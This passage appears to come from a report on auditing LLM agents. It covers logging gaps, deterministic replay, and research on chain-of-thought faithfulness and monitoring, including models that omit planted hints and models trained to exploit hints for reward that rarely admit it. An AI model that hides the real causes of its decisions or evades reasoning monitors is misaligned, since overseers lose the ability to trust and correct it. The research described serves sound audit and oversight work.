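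An empty log is especially ambiguous. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the model Granite 3.3 had perfect path agreement on the alerts because it never called a tool. A broken recorder would produce the same score. *AuditKIT* avoids this problem because it does not score tool use when the records are unavailable, rather than counting missing records as "no call".

Audit logs in commercial products also have gaps. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, changed agents' settings in Microsoft's agent-building product and found that some of the changes were missing from its audit log.

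A log can also contain false entries. For the Claude models in *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent that setting to Anthropic, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who trusted the log would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4's tool sequences varied even with sampling turned off, which the experiment had not tested. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings requested and the settings sent.

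The same software had two other faults. When it could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it recorded the last label on the task's list without marking the substitution, so some of the matching decisions may have come from the software rather than the model. It also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed and left their lists of tool results empty, although those were the cases where an investigator would most need the results.

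Even an accurate copy of the agent's call may not match what ran. A call passes through several pieces of software before it runs, and any of them can alter it. For example, a command to print "test" may arrive without its quotation marks, which changes its meaning. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from coding agents that developers had used on Windows. Among commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text, the command tool in Anthropic's Claude Code altered 12.0%. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time.

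This can mislead anyone investigating a failure. When the failures were judged from the agents' logs alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model, but Yang and colleagues found that the software between the agent and the program had caused more than half. Repeating the run may not expose the fault, because the same software can alter the same command in the same way each time.

Better recorders help, but they do not capture everything. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder built to produce evidence for audits. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and tool call, but scored only 0.652 out of 1 for capturing all the evidence the scenarios declared. It did not yet record some categories of event.

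"Replay" can also mean playing back a record instead of running the agent again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every response from the model and tools and returns the stored responses during playback. The result is identical each time, even if the model is not deterministic. The paper says a successful strict playback proves that the run is reproducible. Such a playback shows that the record contains enough to reconstruct the run, but not that the model would make the same choices again.

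### What fixing the steps achieves

A company can reduce variation in tool paths by deciding the steps in advance. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fixed workflow as one in which developers set the order of the steps and the agent only carries out individual steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 deployed systems it studied. One of them always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but the agent decides how to complete each step.

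In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measured the effect of such constraints. Two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified the clauses of a contract. Both tasks had four steps in a known order. The first set of constraints allowed one tool at each step, checked its output and limited retries. A later version also required the agent to submit a plan that matched the permitted steps before it could call any tool.

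The table gives the share of 100 runs whose entire record matched the most common record, including the plan, tool calls, steps and output.

| Model and task | No constraints | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, loans | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen, contract | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemma, loans | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Gemma, contract | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixing only the steps made the records less repeatable on the contract task for both models. Dhage traced this to the written plans, which gave the same step different names, such as "load_document" and "Load Document". The tool calls and outputs of successful runs matched almost perfectly even without constraints.

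The checked plan removed this variation partly by changing the log. Once a plan passed the check, the software recorded a standard version of it in place of the model's own text. Much of the rise to 100% therefore reflects greater uniformity in the record rather than in the model's behavior. Correctness had little room to improve, since at least 97% of runs were already correct without constraints.

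The constrained agents used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained ones. With the constraints, Qwen finished 14% to 25% sooner, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, possibly because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan.

A fixed workflow's main benefit, which does not depend on these scores, is that code can withhold a tool until the required checks have passed, as in Salesforce's bank-transfer example. But the code cannot make the model take the right action. The two Qwen runs that failed to match on the loan task did so because the model never called the required tool, even after retries.

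The workflow's rules can also be wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared agents that received a checklist or instructions with agents whose software blocked any action that broke the task's rules. More capable agents did better with the checklist or instructions, but results under enforcement stayed flat. The enforcement results mainly measured whether the software had correctly identified the task's requirements, not whether the agent followed the rules.

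Steps fixed in advance suit tasks whose correct path is known, such as those in Dhage's tests. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), existing designs of this kind cannot change their structure in response to evidence the agent finds along the way. A refund workflow with no step for recalls would handle the customer's kettle as an ordinary return on every run, even if the order record showed that it was under a safety recall.

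## Whether a logged chain of thought gives the model's reasons

An action log can show that the refund assistant looked up the order, read the returns policy and refused, but not why it refused. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text seems to explain the decision. In the kettle case, the assistant might note the purchase date, cite the 30-day limit and conclude that the shop owes nothing.

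Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The figure was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it would justify the answer to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. An auditor can judge plausibility by comparing the text with the case and the policy. But faithfulness depends on the model's internal computation, which the text may not describe.

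Suppose two assistants, A and B, both refuse the kettle request and write, "The kettle is six weeks old, which is past the 30-day limit, so I must refuse." A applied the limit, but B refused because of a note in the order record that this customer returns many items. Without the note, B would have paid.

If both systems are deterministic, replaying either case returns the same refusal and the same sentence. Even a hundred replays of B cannot show the note's effect, because every replay includes the note. Running each case once without the note would distinguish the two systems, because A would still refuse and B would pay.

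B's explanation can be wrong because the note can affect the answer in more than one way. The model bases its answer on the original request and records as well as its own reasoning, so the note can change the answer directly. The note can also change which reasoning the model writes, without appearing in it. A blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the early experiments as a test of a simpler account, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer, and the experiments ruled that account out.

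### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the standard test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts. Some prompts included an answer attributed to an expert, and others included example questions whose correct options followed a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Because the researchers had planted the features, they knew one cause of the answer and could look for it in the text.

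The test compares two runs. Suppose a model answers C to a plain question, then B when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The hint has probably changed the answer, so a faithful text should mention it. Over many questions,

disclosure rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the text acknowledges it) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

If the system samples its answers, some will change by chance, and the text cannot acknowledge an influence that did not exist.

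Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed log is not necessarily complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

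Young extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included an earlier answer, hidden metadata and information from unauthorized access. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. All runs used a temperature of zero, so the omissions occurred even with sampling turned off.

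These rates also depend heavily on the grader. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave disclosure rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

One source of disagreement is what counts as acknowledgment. A model might write, "The professor suggests B. Let me check this independently," and then argue for B. The model has mentioned the hint but denied that it decided the answer. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched almost the same set of cases for keywords. In about 98% of the cases where a model followed the professor, a word such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in the reasoning or the answer. The rate for the same type of hint had been 53.9% when a language model judged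 whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the set of hints and the grading rule. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9% doesn't measure how much newer models have improved, because different researchers graded the two models differently.

### Deleting and altering steps

A hint test checks whether the chain of thought mentions one known cause. Another kind of test changes the chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then let the model finish. If inserting a mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not rely on that part of the reasoning.

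How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examined the measure, reports that a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than the others in a family ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

The paraphrasing test checked whether the exact wording carries a hidden code that the model uses but a reader cannot see. Paraphrasing would destroy such a code. But as Lanham and colleagues paraphrased more of the text, the models reached their original answers more often on most tasks, so any hidden code contributed little.

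Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a similar test to individual sentences from 16 models. They measured necessity, the share of sentences that change the answer when removed one at a time, and sufficiency, the share that reproduce the original answer when the model sees only that sentence. A chain in which every step matters should have high necessity and low sufficiency.

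| Model | Film-review sentiment: necessity | Film-review sentiment: sufficiency | School mathematics: necessity | School mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

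Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models do not use their written reasoning to reach their answers, and that models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do use it because they were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

The highest figures are hard to accept. The sentiment task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would reproduce its original answer about half the time. Given a single sentence, o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. A result that far below chance suggests that many outputs contained no readable answer and were counted as changes. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the same task without written reasoning was 3%, also far below chance. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and took the continued failure as proof that Kimi cannot do the task without reasoning, but missing answers would explain it at least as well.

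Missing answers would raise necessity, so they cannot explain the low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but repetition might. If the last two sentences of a solution both give the total as 42, deleting either one leaves the total in place. Low necessity therefore means that no single sentence was essential, but the model may still have used the text as a whole.

Another experiment avoids some of these problems because it compares each model with itself. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". For three models with low necessity on the ordinary tasks, removing a step changed the answer 3% to 18% of the time with a single cue and 28% to 35% of the time with conflicting cues. The models seem to depend more on their written steps when the cues conflict.

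When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 to justify why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A shop that gave its refund assistant the same instruction might get a longer log and learn little more from it.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step without deleting anything. They stopped a model's reasoning at each step, let it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability:

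advantage = P(original answer, continuing from after the step) − P(original answer, continuing from before it)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences in which it stopped to check for an error. They looked equally important, but one left the probability of the original answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. The sentence that raised the probability led the model to a sign error in the position of a point.

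Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline, but all scored well below the ceiling set by measurement noise. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but only a little when it was right. An auditor who reads the reasoning logged for a correct decision and picks the sentence that seems decisive may well pick the wrong one.

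The reasoning may also describe a search whose result was already likely. In some responses from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the chance of ending with the correct answer was above 50% at every step, including the first. This happened in 24% of responses with the model's thinking mode off and 61% with it on. These experiments used mathematics problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger models doing office work could behave differently.

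This test needs varied continuations, so a deterministic server would have to sample them with 50 different recorded seeds.

### When the reasoning text is informative

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the suggestion. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

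To test this, METR took difficult mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and gave the model clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were trivial, while others required calculation, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured how well the model could decode each clue without writing anything down.

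METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. The written reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and the use of a clue in only three runs. According to Du and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) similarly found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

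METR's result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought passes if it shows every major step, even if it misstates where the information came from. In METR's example, a model multiplies the numbers in a clue correctly but writes that it saw them in a dream, and the chain of thought still passes. Under a strict definition that requires the model to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The relaxed definition suits someone watching for misbehavior, who needs to notice that something odd is going on. An auditor who asks which record decided a refund also needs the chain of thought to identify the right source.

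METR also had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. The detection rate was about 99% even for trivial clues, so text that omits a cause can still contain signs of it. Such a detector is less useful when the behavior is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs that did not use one, so about four in five of its alarms would be false.

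The setting was also artificial. With ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. That prompt may also have made the models more likely to write about the clues. METR tried some prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and its main results held.

How far this helps a business depends on whether its tasks need written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing out steps greatly improves performance mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often makes little difference to questions that depend on knowledge. Calculating a partial refund across several discounts probably resembles METR's harder clues. Matching "has stopped working" to a clause about faulty goods may need no written reasoning, so the model could reach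 its decision without the text showing how.

That range of tasks may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the value of monitoring a model's written reasoning might be fragile, and recommended combining such monitoring with other safety methods.

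### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A model's answer comes from a vast number of calculations, and any readable text must omit most of them. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

They first repeated the usual test on three small open models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the texts did not acknowledge the hint. They then ran other tests on the same texts, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those cases at least, the answer depended on reasoning that counts as unfaithful under the hint test.

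A further experiment separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The researchers can show the model the question with or without the hint, and they can insert reasoning that the model wrote with or without the hint.

direct effect = p(hint in question, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

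indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint to the question alone raises this to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If inserting only the reasoning from the hinted run raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed what the models wrote, and this text helped to change the answer even though it did not acknowledge the professor.

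This is good evidence that models don't write their reasoning purely as an afterthought, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. Suppose the note about frequent returns leads assistant B to write a sentence about the 30-day limit, and that sentence then makes it more likely to refuse. The sentence is part of the cause, as Zaman and Srivastava would point out, but an auditor who reads it still doesn't learn about the note.

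Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They drew 128 samples per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k samples acknowledges it. If c of the n samples that followed the hint do so,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint and 16 samples, Gemma-3-4B came close to 90%. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker.

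A high score on this measure is easy to reach. If each run had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, at least one of 16 runs would acknowledge it 89% of the time. But an auditor usually has the text of only the run that decided the case.

The language model that graded these texts was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, mainly because most texts did not mention the hint. Only 36% of the texts it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it missed 69% of the texts that did. Repeated sampling makes at least one false mark more likely. A grader that wrongly marks 5% of texts as acknowledging the hint would wrongly mark at least one of 16 samples more than half the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other faithfulness tests on texts with no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but that check does not cover the scores for repeated samples.

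The sides agree that models leave out influences on their answers and that the text often affects the answer. They disagree about which of these facts should decide whether to call the text faithful, and about where the reasoning takes place. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat a model's internal states as the main site of reasoning and the text as a partial view of it. A rival account attributes much of the benefit of written reasoning to the extra computation it allows. This account is supported by the finding that, on some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the reasoning. Wang points out that settling the question would require experiments that change only the content of the text while holding the amount of computation fixed, and that few experiments do this.

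Wang makes an exception for systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps. For example, the refund assistant could write the purchase date, the fault and the applicable clause into separate fields, and ordinary code could compute the decision from those fields alone. The fields would be the true reasons for the decision, because the code would not read the note about frequent returns. The note could still influence what the model writes in the fields, such as whether it records a fault.

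### What a customer can log

A company that runs an open model can store every token of the model's reasoning, but a customer of a commercial service can store only what the provider returns, which might be the full reasoning, a summary or just the answer. The full reasoning can already omit causes of the answer, and a summary can omit more. Buyers who intend to use reasoning logs as evidence should find out which of these they will receive and whether the provider can change what it returns.

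Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives some idea of what information would be lost if a log left out the reasoning. It covers 10,506 cases in which one of the 12 open models gave a wrong answer that matched the hint.

| Where hint-related keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest disclosure rate in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of cases the hint-related keywords appeared in its reasoning and not in its answer. A log of only its answers would have omitted nearly all the evidence that made it look transparent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 19.6%.

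Keyword counts probably overstate the difference. The list included "consistent", "pattern" and "source", which can appear in ordinary scientific reasoning and are more likely to appear in a text of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. Some models may also have written "professor" only to dismiss the suggestion. However, the cases with no keywords may include questions that the model would have got wrong in the same way without a hint.

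Young suggests that training may have taught models to omit hints from their visible answers. A simpler possible explanation for the omissions is that the answers are short. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, 62% of that model's responses to medical questions were a single token, such as "B", so an auditor had no explanation to check.

### Changing the input instead

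An auditor can also investigate what caused a decision without relying on the model's explanation, by changing one feature of the case and checking whether the decision changes. If the system is repeatable, the auditor needs to run each version only once, as with rewording.

The two kettle messages differ in how they describe the fault and in how they ask for the money. Swapping one part at a time would show which one changed the decision.

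| Description of the fault | Request | Decision if the description matters | Decision if the request matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has stopped working" | "Can I get my money back?" | Refuse | Refuse |
| "is faulty" | "Can I get my money back?" | Refund | Refuse |
| "has stopped working" | "Please refund it" | Refuse | Refund |
| "is faulty" | "Please refund it" | Refund | Refund |

The shop already knows the outcomes in the top and bottom rows, so two more runs would distinguish these explanations. The results might match neither column, for example if the assistant grants a refund only when both parts change.

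The same method can test a logged explanation. If the 30-day limit caused the refusal, the assistant should grant a refund when the kettle is two weeks old. Assistant A would grant it, but assistant B would refuse again because it was reacting to the note. The explanation they both wrote therefore predicts only A's behavior.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a training method. A second model reads the first model's reasoning on one version of a question and predicts its answer to another version, such as one without a cue like a professor's opinion. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. For gpt-oss-120b, this raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of such cues by about 35 percentage points. The score combines the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced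 answers that the second model correctly identifies, so it cannot score well by predicting an influence every time.

The gain was only about 2 points when the altered questions differed in more general ways. It also did not carry over to cues against an answer instead of for one. The training improves only the explanation, and a model may still defer to the professor.

Testing a model by changing its input also has limits, even on a perfectly repeatable system. If the model is close to a tie, an extra comma may reverse the decision, but few people would call the comma the reason for it. If two features would each be enough to cause a refusal, removing either one changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The auditor also has to think of the right feature to change. No auditor would think to delete the note about frequent returns without knowing that the assistant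 had read it, so the action log, with the results of each lookup, helps identify features to test.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works. One adapted copy of the model takes an activation h, the list of numbers that forms the hidden state at one layer, and converts it into a short description. Another copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers as ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

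FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Tools for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each examined a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be false even if it produces a good reconstruction. The description only has to identify the activation, and a false but distinctive sentence could do this as well as a true one. Training keeps the descriptions fluent by holding them close to an initial style, so they will usually read well whether or not they are accurate.

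Experiments can provide better evidence. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the tool's description of its activity mentioned "rabbit". Researchers changed that word to "mouse", converted both versions of the description back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the numbers associated with the description affect the output. Šekrst and Geld add that such a test may still not show what the internal state represents, because several interpretations can predict the same change.

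In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues trained a classifier to tell faithful chains of thought from unfaithful ones by how the model's internal states changed as it wrote them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of a method's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. For the model Qwen3, the classifier averaged 0.749, compared with about 0.575 for a language model that read only the text.

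Internal activity therefore contained evidence that the text did not. But with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, the classifier still misjudged about a quarter of the texts, averaged across the faithful and unfaithful groups. It also had to learn from examples already labeled as faithful or unfaithful, so its results depend on a disputed definition if the labels do.

Both methods also need access to the model's internal activity. A shop that runs an open model on its own server could store that activity with each refund decision, or regenerate it later by replaying the case. A shop that rents a model through a commercial service generally receives only text, so it would have to rely on the provider to apply the methods and report the results.

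## What auditors need, and how much of it a repeatable system supplies

An auditor reviewing the kettle refusal may have a log of tool calls, the model's reasoning text, and a server that returns the same refusal on every replay. How useful each one is depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

### Five questions in an audit

An audit of an automated decision can ask five separate questions:

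- What did the system produce, and what did it do?
- Under which configuration did it run?
- Was the result right under the rule that applied?
- Would a similar case have received the same treatment?
- Why did the system reach this result?

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) sorts similar questions by who asks them. A company wants to know whether it can defend a decision afterwards. An auditor wants to reconstruct what the system did without special access from the vendor, and an employee wants to know whether to rely on an answer or challenge it.

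Replaying a case helps most with the first two questions. The question about similar cases usually requires looking at many decisions together. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated manufacturing incidents by risk. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When reviewers grouped several months of ratings by site, they found that the tool had never rated any incident at one site high-risk.

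The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing plant, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium, and some of those incidents should have been rated high. A repeatable tool would have returned the same plausible rating on every replay, so replaying single incidents would not have exposed the fault.

### The case for small, repeatable models in banking

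A bank may have to reproduce a decision months or years after a model made it. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, argue that regulated finance therefore needs reproducibility more than raw capability. They add that if analysts have to recheck AI-written explanations because the text may have changed, the checking uses up the time that the AI saved. With a repeatable system, a check remains valid as long as the input and configuration stay the same.

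The study tested five models on three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three large banks, wrote client summaries in a fixed format, and turned requests into database queries. Each model ran each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs with identical text at a temperature of zero.

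| Model | Questions on reports | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco call the determinism of the two small models "audit-ready" and recommend these models for all regulated tasks, including credit decisions. They class GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant. Their rule uses only the share of identical outputs at a temperature of zero, C:

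- top tier if C = 1
- middle tier if C is above 0.5 but below 1
- bottom tier if C is 0.5 or less

The researchers acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness, so their results cannot show that either small model makes good credit decisions. A program that approved every loan would reach the top tier. In Khatchadourian's later banking test, the more consistent of two gates matched the bank's rules less often.

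Khatchadourian and Franco's explanation for the differences is also doubtful. They conclude that large models vary because of their architecture, and that small ones are therefore uniquely suited to regulated work. But Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by using batch-invariant kernels, which Khatchadourian and Franco did not test. The three larger models all ran on IBM's cloud service, which may have used different hardware or batches for each. Granite ran there too and did not vary, but 16 identical runs are limited evidence, since the researchers' 95% confidence interval for a score of 100% extends down to 80.6%. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite.

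A bank that runs open models on its own servers can therefore often keep a more capable model and get repeatability by accepting slower output. If the small model makes more wrong decisions, the bank will have more of them to find and correct, even if it can replay them easily.

Some of the study's controls are useful with a model of any size. For example, when a search finds two passages that match a question equally well, their order can vary between runs, which changes the model's prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco's software breaks such ties by fixed rules, starting with which section of the annual report each passage comes from. It also logs the version of the documents it searched, so an auditor can reconstruct the input even if the bank has since updated them.

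### Regenerating 776 assessments

Suzuki makes a stronger case for determinism by testing an entire process. Before a model can assess a document, other software has to extract the text and find the relevant passages, and each of these steps can vary too. Suzuki's pipeline has six stages:

1. It extracts the text, using character-recognition software for scanned pages.
2. It splits the text into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers for searching.
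3. It picks the six passages that best match a requirement.
4. It sends them to the model Gemma 4 31B, which writes a label, a reason and supporting quotations.
5. It removes any quotation that it cannot find in the source, and changes the label to "Cannot determine" if none remain.
6. It stores the result.

The pipeline also records a hash of the output at each stage. If two runs differ, the first hash that doesn't match shows where the difference began.

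Suzuki applied the pipeline to 337 public documents about blood glucose meters, producing 776 assessments. Suzuki then repeated the process with changes that should not affect the result, such as interrupting it, restarting the server, reversing the order of the documents, judging up to 16 items at once, and using another machine with the same type of GPU. Every hash matched for all 776 assessments. Of the 776 written reasons, 746 were distinct, so the pipeline was not just returning a stock answer.

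An auditor can use a repeatable system to regenerate old results. Judging all 776 items took about 20 minutes, so the auditor could recheck every assessment instead of a sample. The auditor would also see exactly which passages the model received, which helps in judging whether the label was reasonable.

A repeatable system also makes the effect of an update visible. If two runs of an unchanged system always match, any difference after an update comes from the update. In Suzuki's tests of commercial services, two runs of gpt-6-luna through Azure gave different labels for an average of 13.7% of prompts. At that rate, one run before an update and one run after it would differ on about 106 of 776 labels, even if the update had no effect. The owner would need many more runs to separate real changes from ordinary variation, and might still not know which individual assessments the update had affected.

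Suzuki demonstrated this by switching to a different GPU, the H100, with the same software and settings. The label changed on 34 of the 776 assessments. The hashes showed that 650 assessments had received identical prompts on both GPUs, and these included 30 of the 34 whose labels changed. Most of the changes therefore arose while the model was running, not during text extraction or search. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly.

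If each requirement has only one right label, at least one of the two GPUs was wrong in each of those 34 cases. Replays on the original GPU would not have revealed this. The comparison doesn't show which GPU was right, and both could be wrong on any of the other 742. Suzuki did not measure accuracy, and states that an assessment can be exactly reproducible and still wrong. But changed labels are a reasonable place for a person to start looking for errors, and Suzuki suggests deliberately varying the configuration to estimate uncertainty.

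Replay can also reveal a change in the configuration that nobody recorded. If the change alters a share s of outputs, replaying n randomly chosen records will produce at least one mismatch with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Moving to the H100 changed the model's full output on 659 of the 776 assessments, or 85%, but changed the label on only 4.4%. Replaying two records and comparing the full text would reveal the new GPU about 98% of the time. An auditor who compared only the labels would need to replay 67 records to have a 95% chance of detecting the change. A business that uses only the label therefore still has a good reason to store the complete output.

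Server settings can matter as much as hardware. Suzuki reduced the amount of prompt text the server could process in one step from 16,600 tokens to 4,096. The output stayed the same when the server judged one item at a time, but when it judged eight at once, the output differed from the original on 114 items in one run and 122 in another. The two runs also differed from each other on 143 items, so the pipeline was no longer repeatable. A test with one item at a time would have missed this problem.

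Nobody outside Suzuki's company has yet reproduced these results. The recorded configuration lists the models, libraries and settings but not the pipeline's own source code, so an auditor would need a separate record of the code version.

### When to rely on a stored record instead

A business may need its evidence for longer than it can keep the system running. According to Suzuki, EU rules require medical device makers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implantable devices. A type of GPU may not be available for that long, and providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice. A company can archive an open model's weights, drivers and software, but running them on new hardware may change some results, as it did on the H100. The stored output is then the only evidence of what the system originally produced.

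Ozturk and Aydiner distinguish generation determinism, in which the model produces the same output again, from record determinism, in which the same checks on a stored record always give the same result. Record determinism doesn't require running the model again, so it is possible even if the output was randomly sampled or the original hardware no longer exists.

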